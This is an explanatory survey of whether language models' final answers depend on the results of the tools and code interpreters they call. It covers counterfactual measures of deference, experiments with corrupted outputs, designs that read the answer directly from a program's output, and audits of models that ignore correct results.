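# Whether language models' final answers defer to the results of the tools and code they run

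## How a tool result reaches an answer, and what it means to defer to it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers often connect such models to tools such as a calculator, a search engine, a database, or a code interpreter, which runs code the model has written and returns whatever the code prints. On its own, a model makes mistakes in long arithmetic and has no information about events after its training ended. A short program can do the arithmetic, and a web search can find the newer information.

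In most of these systems, surrounding software returns the tool's output to the model as text (the tool result), and the model then writes the final answer itself. In some designs, software instead copies the result straight into the answer. Without such a design, a correct calculation in the log and a number in the reply do not prove that the model based its reply on the calculation. The model may have reached the number by its own reasoning, or may have given a different answer altogether. Deference means that the answer is based on the result. This is a claim about cause and effect, so comparing the two numbers is not enough to establish it.

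### The tool-call loop

The developer's instructions describe the available tools and the format for requesting them. To call a tool, the model writes text in that format as part of its ordinary output, for example a block of Python code between two markers. Software around the model scans the output for the closing marker and halts generation when it appears. The software then runs the code outside the model and inserts whatever the program prints into the model's context, which is all the text the model uses to predict what comes next. The model then resumes generating, and may write more reasoning, make another call or finish.

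The usual name for solving problems in this alternating way is tool-integrated reasoning. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, write it as a cycle. Let $q$ be the question, $M$ the model, $E$ the environment that runs code, and $h$ everything that has accumulated so far. In each round the model produces some reasoning $r$ and some code $c$, and the environment returns a result $o$:

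$$(r, c) \sim M(q, h), \qquad o = E(c)$$

The three pieces $(r, c, o)$ then join $h$, and the next round starts. When the model stops calling tools it produces the answer $y$:

$$y \sim M(q, h)$$

where $h$ now contains every result. The sign $\sim$ means that the model draws its text from a probability distribution, so a second run may come out differently. The equals sign marks a step of another kind. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, treat a call as a deterministic transition: the outside program computes the output, and that output becomes the next stretch of text with no prediction involved. The result is therefore as good as the code and the interpreter. But the answer is a prediction again.

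The model makes that prediction one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step it computes a probability for every candidate token based on the whole context: the question, the developer's instructions, the model's own reasoning, the code and the result. If the interpreter has printed 1591, the model becomes more likely to write "1591", but having written "so the product is 1581" a few lines earlier makes it more likely to write "1581". The loop itself doesn't give the interpreter's text priority over the model's, so any priority must come from training or from the instructions. Those instructions vary a good deal. One of the prompts that Xu and colleagues reproduce describes code results as only auxiliary and adds, "you can choose to believe or not believe it."

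*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) separated the decision to call a tool from the writing of the answer. The model first received a question with tools attached. If it made a valid call, the software inserted a prepared result, and the model then wrote its answer with further calls switched off. This separation helps experimenters distinguish a model that never called the tool from one that called it and disregarded the result, even if both give the same wrong answer.

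### Dependence and agreement

The prior answer is the answer the model gives, or would give, without the tool. A conflict exists when the prior answer and the tool result differ. Deference is dependence of the final answer on the result: had the result been different, the answer would have been different accordingly. Since models draw their answers at random, the definition is easier to handle as a difference between two probabilities. For a question whose answer is simply the printed number, take the real result $o$ and some other value $o'$, keep everything before the result the same, and compute

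$$P(y = o' \mid q, h, o') - P(y = o' \mid q, h, o)$$

The left-hand term is the chance that the model answers $o'$ after seeing $o'$. Subtracting the right-hand term removes the runs in which the model would have answered $o'$ anyway. A difference near 1 means full deference, and a difference near 0 means none.

Agreement is a simpler quantity than deference. It is the share of runs in which the final answer equals the tool's result. A model can agree with a tool every time without deferring to it at all. For example, a model that multiplies flawlessly will agree with a calculator on every product, even if it never uses the calculator's results.

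Agreement between a model's answer and a tool's result is stronger evidence that the answer depended on the tool when the model was less likely to reach that result unaided. For 2 + 2, agreement is no evidence, because the model could easily have answered correctly without the tool. A proof by Lin and Xu uses a question at the other extreme, which asks for the $m$-bit output of a random function, an idealised version of the hash functions used in cryptography. A model can get the value by calling the tool, but without it can only guess, with probability $2^{-m}$ of being right. At 256 bits, a correct answer is practically proof that the model relied on the tool.

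Most real tasks lie between. *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) used agreement to measure deference in a task where a 7-billion-parameter language model sorted research papers from a citation network into 40 subject classes. The tool was a graph neural network, a separate predictor that uses the links between papers. The model's answers matched the tool's prediction 97.6 to 99.2% of the time, but matched the answers it gave without the tool only 17 to 37% of the time. Even by the least favourable of these figures, the model gave the tool's class instead of its own on at least three papers in five. Some of that gap is noise, because the answers were sampled with some randomness and two runs without the tool would not always match either. Still, such high agreement with the tool, when the model's own answers so often differed, is good indirect evidence that its final answers depended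 on the tool.

Low agreement is harder to interpret, because it can occur even when a model isn't sceptical of the tool. The smallest model in the same experiment, with half a billion parameters, matched the tool on at most 10% of papers. But it rarely managed to call the tool, making about 0.3 calls per paper in the group for which Wang and Vemuri give a count. When it produced no readable answer, the test software filled in a default class.

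### The product 37 × 43

Suppose a model must multiply 37 by 43. Without a tool, it answers 1581 because it gets 37 × 40 = 1480 right but then adds 101 instead of 111. With an interpreter, it writes `print(37 * 43)` and gets the correct result, 1591, which conflicts with its prior answer.

If the model now answers 1591, it has probably adopted the result, but writing the program also takes it through the problem a second time, and it might add correctly on that pass. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) allow for this possibility in a causal graph. They studied models that inspect a picture by cropping and enlarging parts of it, and they drew three routes from question to answer: a direct route without any tool, a route through the content of the returned crop, and a shortcut in which making a call shifts the answer regardless of what comes back.

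There is evidence that this shortcut occurs in practice. Wang, Peng and colleagues measured how much the probability of the correct option exceeded that of the most probable wrong option, before and after each call. They then repeated the measurement with a crop from another part of the same picture. For a model named DeepEyes, the difference grew by an average of 0.412 after the requested crop and 0.359 after the unrelated one, so only 0.053 of the increase came from what the requested crop showed.

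If the model answers 1581, the result has had no effect on the number. The model may have ignored the result, or it may have overridden it, which means it considered the result but rejected it in favour of its prior answer. The final answer is the same in both cases, so only the reasoning trace, the text the model writes while working, can show that the result was overridden ("the code gives 1591, but my calculation shows 1581"). An answer such as 1951 matches neither number and suggests that the model made a copying error or did some new arithmetic.

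An experimenter can then have the software change the printed value to 1691 before the model sees it, while keeping the question, reasoning and code the same. This is a corrupted result. Comparing the model's answer after the original value with its answer after the corrupted one is far more informative than looking at either answer alone.

| Answer after 1591 | Answer after 1691 | What the pair shows |
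|---|---|---|
| 1591 | 1691 | The answer follows the result. This is deference. |
| 1591 | 1591 | Either the model never needed the result, or it caught the error in 1691 and recalculated. |
| 1591 | 1581 | The result matters, but not every value succeeds: 1591 displaced the prior answer and 1691 did not. |
| 1581 | 1581 | The model keeps its prior answer against both values. |
| 1581 | 1691 | The model rejects a correct result and adopts a wrong one. Chance variation is a likely cause, and only repeated runs can rule it out. |

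The pair 1591 and 1591 is the hard one to interpret, because a model can catch the error in 1691 without doing the multiplication. Two positive numbers that add up to 80 have a product of at most 40 × 40 = 1600, so 1691 is too large. Checking the last digit wouldn't reveal the error, since 7 × 3 ends in 1 and so does 1691. A model that uses the upper bound will reject the corrupted value but may still accept 1591 from the tool without calculating the product itself.

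The experimenter must also decide what happens after the change. *Project Ariadne* (2026) contains a notation for altering one step of a model's reasoning and rerunning the model from that point, so that all later steps may change too. In this notation, replacing a tool result $o$ with $o'$ would be written $do(o = o')$. Rerunning the model is realistic, since a model that does not accept 1691 may well run its code again, but it mixes the effect of the altered result itself with the effects of the model's response to it.

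Wang, Peng and colleagues ran into this problem. When they replaced every crop during a run, the accuracy of the model Mini-o3 on one benchmark fell from 87.8% to 23.6%. But in 84.8% of the runs, the model had kept making calls until it reached the limit. When they forced an answer at the limit, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed well below its normal level, so only part of the fall was due to missing answers. Their measurement on single crops avoids the problem by keeping all the earlier text identical and reading the probabilities immediately after the crop. However, it captures the model's leaning at that moment rather than the answer it would eventually have written.

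### Cases that strain the definition

Sometimes the model's prior answer matches the tool's result. For 12 × 12, the model would answer 144 without the interpreter, the interpreter prints 144, and the final answer is 144. No number of ordinary runs can show whether that final answer depends on the result. The definition still applies, because it concerns what the model would have answered if the interpreter had printed 154.

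In practice, such cases tend to look as if the model is ignoring the tool. Wang, Peng and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B made 64% of its calls when the correct option already led by more than 0.95. On those calls, the content of the crop contributed about zero on average, compared with 0.55 on the others, because the model had little room to become more confident. The substitute crop was also merely unrelated to the question. A corrupted number contradicts the model outright, so it could change an answer that an unhelpful picture would not.

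Another difficulty is that a program may only print an answer the model has already chosen. Having settled on 1581, the model may write `print(1581)`, receive 1581 and report it. If the printed text is changed to 1681, the answer may well change to 1681 too, so by the definition the model defers to the result, even though the interpreter has computed nothing. Deference to a result therefore doesn't show that the model relied on a computation. Showing that requires reading the code or intervening before the tool call. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes a test that intervenes before the call, in which the model must pass an intermediate product, such as a list of true-or-false judgements, to a tool that applies a fixed rule to it. The experimenters edit the list and check whether the call contains the edited version. If it contains the old version, the model has been working from something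 other than the edited list.

Models also run code to check an answer they have already found. Lin and Xu saw models trained with an interpreter use it for exploration and verification, as well as for offloading heavy calculation. The word "accordingly" in the definition matters here because deferring to a check doesn't mean repeating its output. If the model tests its guess with `print(37 * 43 == 1581)`, the interpreter prints False, and deferring means dropping 1581 and looking for another number. When a check succeeds, the answer stays the same, so deference would show only in what the model does when a check fails. A model that keeps its answer whatever its checks return is not deferring.

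Misreading is the reverse of idle agreement, because the answer depends on the result but doesn't match it. Suppose the interpreter prints 1591 and the model writes 1951. The answer matches neither the result nor the prior answer, so a simple scoring program would count the result as ignored. But if changing the printed result to 1691 changes the answer to 1961, the model is using the result and copying it wrongly. Rounding and rewording cause a milder version of this problem for automatic scoring. Soni's rule-based classifier marked a result as ignored when the expected value was missing from the answer, which can penalise a faithful paraphrase. Soni therefore added two language models as judges and took a majority vote. The two judges together overruled the classifier in 8.4% of cases.

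A model may be right to reject a result. If it means to compute 37 × 43 but types `print(37 * 34)`, the interpreter will print 1258 with no error message. This is a silent failure, a tool call that returns a wrong or unusable result without warning. A model that notices the swapped digits and answers 1591 has rightly overridden the result. Deference, as defined here, describes what an answer depends on and implies no praise or blame. When Xu and colleagues set their method so that the models trusted every result of their own code, accuracy on mathematics problems dropped considerably, which is some evidence that always deferring makes answers worse.

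### Three rates and their denominators

Studies of deference usually report a percentage, and percentages with similar names can have quite different denominators. Two of the common ones come from experiments with corrupted results. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, define the adoption rate as

$$\text{adoption rate} = \frac{\text{runs in which the answer carries the corrupted content}}{\text{runs in which the model received a corrupted result}}$$

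A high adoption rate is not necessarily a fault. If a model has no idea of today's exchange rate, it can hardly do otherwise than report what the tool returned. Yang and colleagues therefore compute a further rate for items that the model can handle alone, meaning that it answered correctly in at least two of three runs without the tool:

$$\text{displacement rate} = \frac{\text{adopting runs, on items the model answers correctly without the tool}}{\text{runs with a corrupted result, on the same items}}$$

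They call this the "override rate". "Displacement rate" is a less confusing name, because here the corrupted result displaces the model's answer, whereas "overriding" above refers to a model overriding a result.

The result-ignore rate comes from Soni's benchmark, where the inserted values are the ones the model is supposed to use:

$$\text{result-ignore rate} = \frac{\text{tasks on which the model called the tool and did not use the result}}{\text{all tasks that require the tool}}$$

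The result-ignore rate is calculated over all 750 tasks that needed a tool, including those on which the model never called one. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate in the comparison, 30.4%, but it skipped the tool on 20.6% of the tasks. Among the tasks on which it had a result to ignore, the rate was about 38%.

Xu and colleagues, whose audit named the "Tool Ignored" error, instead report the share of a model's wrong answers in which the code had returned a correct result. This share can differ widely from the other measures. If a model faces 1,000 tasks, calls the tool on 800, ignores a correct result on 80 and gives 300 wrong answers, including those 80, its result-ignore rate is 8%, or 10% per call, but the ignored results account for 27% of its wrong answers. If the model then improves on unrelated problems until only 160 wrong answers remain, that share rises to 50%, although the model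 treats tool results exactly as before.

Even a single study may count runs in more than one way. For web search, Yang and colleagues include only runs in which the altered value reached the model. In their main test with a code interpreter, they include every scheduled run, and they count the model as not adopting the result if the run had no readable final number or broke off because of a connection error. Only 263 of the 25,200 runs fell into these two groups, so these runs can hardly have changed the averages.

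The choice matters more in their supplementary search test on 90 questions. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the altered value in 59.3% of the runs in which it received one, and Grok 4.6 in 48.9%. This rate per exposure measures how often a model adopts a bad result that it has in front of it. However, the altered value reached Claude Sonnet 5 on only 60% of the questions and Grok 4.6 on all of them, so the order reverses over all 90 questions, with roughly 36% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 48.9% for Grok 4.6. This rate per question measures how often a user would end up with the bad value.

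The studies also define conflict differently, because a model's prior answer is not directly visible. Yang and colleagues measure the prior answer in separate runs without the tool. Soni chooses returned values that contradict what a model has plausibly memorised, and notes that the benchmark records only observable behaviour and cannot establish where a competing value came from. Xu and colleagues had a language model read each transcript and decide whether the reasoning contradicted the code's output. Their instructions for identifying correct results are also loose. They define "correct" as "including correct answer and correct thinking", which could include a program that printed a sound intermediate step but never reached the answer. For all these reasons, a 5% from one study and a 25% from another may describe similar models, and it is unsafe to compare them directly unless the studies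 use the same denominator and the same test for conflict.

### What an altered result can miss

The most direct test of deference available is to alter a tool's result and see whether the model adopts it. If a model answers 1691 after seeing an altered result of 1691, the number almost certainly came from that result, which is strong evidence that the model depends on the tool. If the model rejects the altered result, that is much weaker evidence of independence, because it may have rejected this particular value for looking wrong and may still routinely rely on ordinary results.

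Yang and colleagues' interpreter experiment shows how much the choice of false value matters. Their software multiplied or divided every printed number by a factor $r = 1 + p/100$, with $p$ between 1 and 100 at the milder level of corruption, and in half of the problems it also reversed the sign. For example, multiplying 1591 by $r$ with $p$ at about 6.3 gives 1691. Reversing the sign as well gives −1691, which cannot be the product of two positive numbers. Pooled over 14 models, the adoption rate was 56.3% when the sign stayed the same and 14.7% when it was reversed. For one of them, Gemma-4-31B, the rates were 40.9% and zero. Anyone who tested that model only with reversed signs would have concluded that it ignores its interpreter.

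That conclusion would be hard to reconcile with the models' accuracy when the results are correct. Six of the 14 models, including Gemma-4-31B, also worked through the problems with an interpreter that returned correct results. They averaged 99.8% correct, compared with about 86% without any tool. The 14-point gain is difficult to explain if the models were not using the results.

It also matters whether a model can find the answer another way. In *Breaking the Chain*, models' reactions to an edited intermediate step depended on the direction of the edit and on whether they could still reach the answer from the original input. With arithmetic there is nearly always another way, though some operations are easier than others. Among corruptions that preserved the sign, Yang and colleagues found an adoption rate of 20.5% for additions and 64.4% for multiplications. The models probably trusted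 the interpreter no less when adding, but could more easily see that a sum was wrong. A model cannot check an altered share price this way, so one that accepts it may be no more deferential than one that rejects a bad sum.

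## Designs that take the answer directly from a tool's output

In a direct read-out, software writes the final answer by copying the tool's result, so anyone can read the software to check whether the answer depends on that result. Deference needs measuring only when the model writes the answer itself. Several research groups built direct read-out systems between 2021 and 2023, mostly because the language models of the time were bad at arithmetic. In the earliest systems, the software controlled only a few digits inside a line of working, while in later ones it controlled the whole reply.

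### Calculator annotations

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school-level word problems with written solutions, and trained models of the GPT-3 family on it. The models often miscalculated, so the training solutions also contained calculator annotations. An annotation repeats a calculation between double angle brackets, as in `37*43 = <<37*43=1591>>1591`. During training this is ordinary text that the model learns to imitate. During testing, software watches for it:

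1. The model writes `<<37*43=`.
2. The software recognises a well-formed expression and passes `37*43` to Python, which returns 1591.
3. The software writes 1591 as the next tokens, whatever the model would have predicted.
4. The model continues from there. It writes the number again in its sentence and goes on with the solution.

The model cannot write its own result inside the calculator's brackets, but it does write the number that follows them, choose the numbers for the next calculation and write the last line. *Calc-X and Calcformers* (2023) prints a complete GSM8K solution about a girl who sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The calculator's total, 72, appears in brackets, and the final answer appears separately after four hash signs. The model has to copy 72 into its sentence and then again into the last line. Copying a number from a few words back is easy for a language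 model, so the final answer will nearly always match the calculator's result, but the software doesn't enforce this.

The model also predicts the digits itself when it doesn't write an annotation, because the calculator acts only on annotations. The process that added annotations to the training solutions quite often skipped lines that could have had one. If Python raises an error or takes too long, the software skips the annotation and the model predicts the digits as usual.

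Correcting the arithmetic in a model's prose also helped only a little. In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) used an external calculator to correct the equations that Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, wrote in its reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 63.1% to 65.4%. They attribute the small gain to the calculator's rigid matching, which missed many of the calculations it should have corrected. Accuracy reached 71.6% when Codex wrote a program and software took the answer from the program's output.

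### The program as the answer

*PAL* (Program-Aided Language models; Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) proposed nearly the same method at almost the same time. The model writes a program to solve the problem instead of solving it itself, and software runs the program once, at the end.

Take a bakery that fills 37 trays with 43 rolls each and sells 1,200 rolls. How many are left? The model writes:

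```python
trays = 37
rolls_per_tray = 43
sold = 1200
baked = trays * rolls_per_tray
answer = baked - sold
```

The software runs these lines, reads 391 from the variable `answer` and shows it to the user. A model that calculates 37 × 43 as 1581 would give 381 if it wrote the answer itself, but here it writes nothing after the program.

The model learns this format from a few worked examples in its prompt. In PAL, those examples contain programs but no final answers, so the model has no example of stating one. Any remarks in ordinary language go into comments, which Python ignores. Chen and colleagues' version likewise takes the answer from a variable named `ans`.

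The benefit of taking the answer from an interpreter is clearest with large numbers. Gao and colleagues made a harder version of GSM8K by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Codex's accuracy fell from 65.6% to 23.1% when it reasoned in prose, but only from 72.0% to 61.2% when it wrote programs. In 16 of the 25 cases they inspected, the prose reasoning was nearly identical for the small and large numbers. The errors in those cases were in the arithmetic, which the interpreter does when the model writes a program.

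Some designs use languages other than Python. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split the work into translation, in which a model turns the question into a chain of symbolic steps, and problem solving, in which a deterministic solver works out the answer. They wanted accurate answers and also reasoning that showed how each answer was reached. When a model reasons in prose and then answers, the prose may have little to do with how it reached the answer. Because the solver computes the answer from the chain, the chain shows how the answer was produced, and Lyu and colleagues therefore call the method faithful by construction. *Logic-LM* (2023) applies the same division to logic puzzles, with a logic programming engine among its solvers, and adds a third stage that turns the solver's symbolic answer back into ordinary language.

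### The guarantee as an argument

Let $c$ be the program, $E$ the environment that runs it, and $R$ the rule that reads the answer off the output, for example "take the value of `answer`". The final answer is

$$y = R(o), \qquad o = E(c)$$

Nothing else contributes to $y$. Suppose an experimenter replaces the output $o$ with another output $o'$ from which $R$ reads a different answer. The measure of deference then becomes

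$$P(y = R(o') \mid o') - P(y = R(o') \mid o) = 1 - 0 = 1$$

In these designs, the final answer defers fully to the tool because the software takes it directly from the tool's output. This holds regardless of the model's assessment of the interpreter or the wording of its reasoning, so no experiment is needed to establish it.

The argument has two premises: that the software takes the answer from the output by a fixed rule, and that nothing changes the answer afterwards. It holds even if the program is wrong. If the model types `rolls_per_tray = 34`, the interpreter computes 1258 − 1200 and the user reads 58, which depends on the tool result as much as 391 would have. *Logic-LM* says its reasoning is faithful as long as the problem formulation is correct. That condition is about whether the answer fits the question. *HyperLogic* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese logic problems whose reference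 answers come from running a solver, notes that a solver can run correctly and still return an answer that misrepresents the original text. *HyperLogic* had two models translate each problem independently, then added several layers of auditing and a review by human experts.

Taking the answer directly from a program's output prevents the model from disregarding the result, but it doesn't correct errors in the program itself. Chen and colleagues examined 198 answers marked wrong on numerical questions about financial tables and text. In 47% the program used the wrong values, in 33% its logic was wrong, and in 15% it had both faults. They judged the remaining 5% to be correct. None of the actual errors came from faulty arithmetic or from disregarding the program's result.

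A design that takes the answer directly from a tool's output also passes on the tool's errors. The models that Yang and colleagues tested seldom adopted interpreter outputs with a reversed sign. A strict read-out would adopt all of them, and would tell a baker that −391 rolls are left. Software can reject negative counts if someone writes that rule beforehand, but a model can reject an absurd number without such a rule.

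Voting makes the final answer less dependent on any single tool output. Gao and colleagues also had the model write 40 programs for each question and took the most frequent result, which raised accuracy on GSM8K from 72.0% to 80.4%. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a similar method in LINC, a system that translates a question into logic several times and takes the majority of the solver's answers. With 40 programs, the final answer still depends entirely on the results taken together, but changing one of them seldom changes the winner. An experimenter who altered a single output might therefore wrongly conclude that the system ignores its interpreter.

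### Hard-coded values, crashes and last steps

A program that only prints an answer the model has already chosen also satisfies both premises, and partial cases are harder to spot. If the model does a multiplication without running code and writes `baked = 1581`, the interpreter correctly subtracts 1200 and the user reads 381. That answer comes from the tool's output but still depends on the model's own multiplication.

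Some hard-coding is unavoidable. One of Gao and colleagues' examples lists a chair, two potatoes, a cauliflower, a lettuce, two tables, a cabbage, two onions and three fridges, and asks how many vegetables there are. The program contains a table of the vegetables with their quantities, and the interpreter adds them up to 7. The model classified the items when it wrote the table, so if it had left out the cauliflower, the interpreter would have returned 6. Codex answered 96.7% of such questions correctly this way, against 73.0% when it reasoned in prose, but the interpreter only did a short sum for each answer.

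Models can also reason in a program's comments instead of its code, which probably leaves little for the program to compute. Chen and colleagues found that this sometimes happened when they gave the model instructions without worked examples. To discourage it, they made the model slightly less likely at each step to generate the hash sign, which starts a comment in Python.

If the program crashes, there is no output to use as the answer. For example, the model might define `rolls_per_tray` and later type `roll_per_tray`, which makes Python stop with an error. The developer can then have the software report that it has no answer, ask the model for a new program, or ask the model to answer in prose. The first two options keep the guarantee that any answer comes from a program's output. Falling back on prose loses that guarantee on the questions for which the model couldn't write a working program,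 which are likely to be the harder ones. Cobbe and colleagues' calculator has a fallback of this kind for single calculations. The system's overall accuracy doesn't show how often the fallback was used, so the developer has to log which method produced each answer.

A solver can fail to give the right answer even when it runs without crashing. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) describes a system in which a model translates the problem into constraints and an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all be true at once, draws the conclusions. The strict version relies entirely on the solver, but its guarantee holds only if the translation has no errors. Real translations contain errors and some questions have no unique answer, so the system relaxes the logic in these cases.

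A third exception to taking the answer directly from the output is a step that the model writes after the result comes back. Chen and colleagues needed this step for AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. In their example, a program computes that two trains will meet 2.05 hours after 11 a.m., but the options are clock times, so the result has to be converted to 1:03 p.m. For such questions, the model ends its program with a signal to keep prompting. The software then adds the computed value to the question and takes whatever the model writes next as the answer. Their pseudocode has a separate branch for the remaining questions, which uses the program's value directly as the answer. None of the other seven datasets they tested needed the extra step.

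*Logic-LM* leaves the same choice open in its third stage, where either a fixed rule or a language model translates the solver's answer back into prose. A fixed rule preserves the guarantee because it is part of $R$. If a language model does the translation, whether the final answer follows the solver has to be tested.

### Returning results to the model

*ART* (Automatic Reasoning and Tool-use), by Paranjape, Lundberg and colleagues (2023), describes a system between the program designs and today's tool-call loops. The model writes a numbered series of sub-questions, some of which name a tool, and receives each tool's output before it continues. A line for the answer follows the last sub-question.

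Paranjape and colleagues' running example is a physics problem about a rope with a tension of 72 newtons at an angle of 35 degrees. A search finds the formula for the horizontal part of the force, Codex turns the formula into Python, and the interpreter evaluates it. The exact value is about 58.98, and the answer line reads "59N". They note that the language model rounds the number and adds the unit, because the system has no tool for either.

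Software can restore the guarantee by replacing the model's answer with the execution result. In the rope problem, the user would then read 58.9789 and have to guess the unit. An experiment on questions about units of measurement suggests that this omission would matter. One of the researchers corrected five of the system's programs by hand and added a step that attaches the right unit. With these programs as examples, accuracy rose from 54% to 95%. A program can print its own unit, but the model then has to choose the right format before it sees any result.

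The same limitation extends beyond format, because a program that runs once at the end has to be complete before any result exists. It cannot contain a formula that the model has yet to find, and the model cannot reword a search that returned nothing helpful. Gao and colleagues recognized that the program could be run in pieces, with each result returned to the model, but chose a single execution for simplicity. Tool-integrated reasoning returns results to the model as it works. This gives up the guarantee that the final answer matches the tool's output, but it lets the model choose each step based on the previous one, fix a misspelt variable after reading the error message, and explain the result in words.

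ART scored about the same as Program of Thoughts on math word problems, with 71.0% against 71.6% on GSM8K and 54.2% against 54.1% on AQuA. The comparison is rough because the two systems used somewhat different models. But ART could handle a wider range of questions. Chen and colleagues suspected that writing programs was a poor fit for StrategyQA, which tests common knowledge. ART could search while it reasoned, and it scored 66.4% on StrategyQA, compared with 59.4% without its tools. Across the tasks for which ART had no worked examples, tools raised its scores by an average of over 12 percentage points.

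A model that writes its own answer can correct a bad tool result. For example, it can use the fact that the bakery made well over 1,500 rolls to reject an output of 58 and look for the typing error. But it can also write 381 when the tool correctly returned 391. The loop has no rule that allows only the corrections, because such a rule would need the right answer to distinguish them from errors.

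### Prose answers and agents

Most people who use a language model want sentences, and a read-out that returns a bare number doesn't provide them. One compromise is to let the model write the sentences and let software write the numbers. In 2023 Hennigen and colleagues proposed text with symbolic references, which are placeholders that point to entries in the source data. For the bakery, the data might hold the entries `baked`, `sold` and `left`, and the model would write:

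```text
The bakery made {baked} rolls and has {left} of them left.
```

Software replaces the placeholders with 1591 and 391, so each number in the sentence comes directly from the tool's output. If `left` had been 400, the sentence would have shown 400.

Placeholders do not protect the words between them. The model can choose the wrong entry and report that `{sold}` rolls are left, which makes the sentence false even though the number comes from the data. It can also type a figure by hand instead of using a placeholder, or write that sales "fell to" a value that was in fact a rise. Software can catch typed figures by refusing any digits outside a placeholder, but it would also refuse harmless ones such as a year. A program that fills in blanks cannot detect the other two errors, because they depend on what the sentence means.

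*Proof-Carrying Numbers* (2025) instead checks displayed numbers against the source data. With this kind of check, the model may write the number itself, and software compares it with the data before the user sees it. If the model ignores a result of 391 and writes 381, the software detects the mismatch. The check tests whether the number matches the data, not whether the model deferred to the tool, but that difference hardly matters to a user who only wants the right figure.

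The check's reliability depends on its tolerance and on which values the software compares each number with. An exact comparison would reject "59" for 58.98, and a loose one would accept 381 for 391, an error of only 2.6%. If the software accepts a match anywhere in the data, a small number such as 12 will often pass by coincidence in a large table. The comparison is meaningful only if the answer specifies which entry each displayed number is supposed to report.

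Agents are systems in which a model makes a series of tool calls to carry out a task. Some software frameworks for building them have a setting that returns a tool's output directly as the final answer. A developer might turn it on for a tool that looks up an account balance. When the model calls that tool, the software ends the series of calls and passes the output to the user, so the model cannot rephrase, round or contradict it.

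This setting applies PAL's read-out to a single call, and it has the same weakness on the input side because the model still decides whether to call the tool and writes the request. If the model answers from memory, the setting has no effect, and if it requests the wrong account, the user receives the exact balance of that account. A poorly written tool may also return an error message, which would then become the reply. The setting suits only questions that one call can answer. Someone who asks whether their balance will cover next month's rent would receive only the balance and have to compare it with the rent themselves.

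### Reading an answer out of a large result, or writing code to extract it

The results in these examples are all short, but business software tends to return long structured records with the answer somewhere inside. In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of extracting it. In one, the model read the record and wrote the answer. In the other, a direct read-out, the model wrote Python code to extract the answer, and software ran the code and used its output as the answer.

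The study used real JSON responses from six online services, for tasks such as hotel booking, car hire and company filings. JSON is a common text format of named fields and lists. The average response length ranged from 24,000 to 74,000 characters, depending on the service. The 1,298 questions were of three types. Extractive questions ask for one value, filtering questions ask for all entries that meet a condition, and aggregation questions combine several entries, for instance into a total.

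Code was more accurate overall for 13 of the 15 models, and for all 15 on filtering and aggregation. On extractive questions, reading was more accurate for 10 of the 15, including Claude 4 Sonnet, which is a strong programmer. The choice made a difference of between 2 and 47 percentage points, depending on the model. For GPT-4o, Kate and colleagues also counted how many individual answers changed when the model switched from reading to code, with a description of the record's structure available in both cases:

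| Question type | Right when reading, wrong with code | Wrong when reading, right with code |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 14% | 1% |
| Filtering | 8% | 26% |
| Aggregation | 2% | 40% |
| All questions | 9% | 18% |

This is what one would expect if reading and computing fail on different kinds of question. To find one value, a model only needs to read it, and writing a program adds a chance of error. To total forty prices without code, the model would have to do the arithmetic itself, which PAL was designed to avoid. Crashes caused very few of the errors with code, at least in the better models. Almost all of the wrong answers from GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet came from programs that ran but returned the wrong result.

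Models also read the record less accurately as it grew. Between 10,000 and 80,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral Large, and models did better when the answer was near the end. A model that misses the right entry in 80,000 tokens has failed to find the result, but from the outside this looks the same as ignoring it. Part of the measured gap may also come from wording, because the main score required an exact match and models that read the record tended to add words around the answer.

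None of the 15 models got much more than three-quarters of the questions right with either method. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, and Kate and colleagues expect newer models to handle more of these questions directly. They considered sending each question to whichever method suits its type, but the best of the four models they tested for this sorting recognised the type only 80% of the time, and developers would have to maintain two systems.

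In these tests, code was most accurate when the model could see the full record while writing it. A description of the structure alone was not enough, because it left out details such as prices stored as text beginning with "USD", a prefix the program has to remove before adding them. But a model that sees the whole record can also read off the answer and type it into the program as a fixed value. If the software withholds the record, the value has to come from running the code on the data. Withholding the record gave the firmest guarantee of this among the configurations tested, but it was less accurate than showing the model even a shortened record.

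## Correct results that models ignore or override

A model that writes its own final answer can run a correct program, receive the right number and still reply with a wrong one. This cannot happen when the program's output is returned directly as the answer. Xu and colleagues (2026) studied models that solve maths problems with code and found that, for at least 15% of wrong answers, the model had received a correct result and not used it. Soni (2026) studied models that look up facts such as share prices, and most of them ignored a result on less than 6% of tasks. Much of the gap between these figures disappears when they are calculated with the same denominator, since the first is a share of wrong answers and the second is a share of tasks.

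### An audit of 32,000 maths solutions

Xu and colleagues audited more than 32,000 solutions from open models that work with a Python interpreter. They report results for ToRL-7B, VerlTool-7B, SimpleTIR-7B and Effective-CIR-7B. All four started as Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Their developers then trained them to use the interpreter through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to a reward, typically given for a correct answer.

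A separate language model read each solution next to the reference answer and gave it one of three labels:

- the reasoning contradicted the code's output, and the model went with its reasoning;
- the reasoning contradicted the code's output, and the model went with the output;
- neither of these.

Between 40% and 60% of the solutions with a wrong final answer contained a contradiction. In over half of the conflicts, the model kept to its own reasoning.

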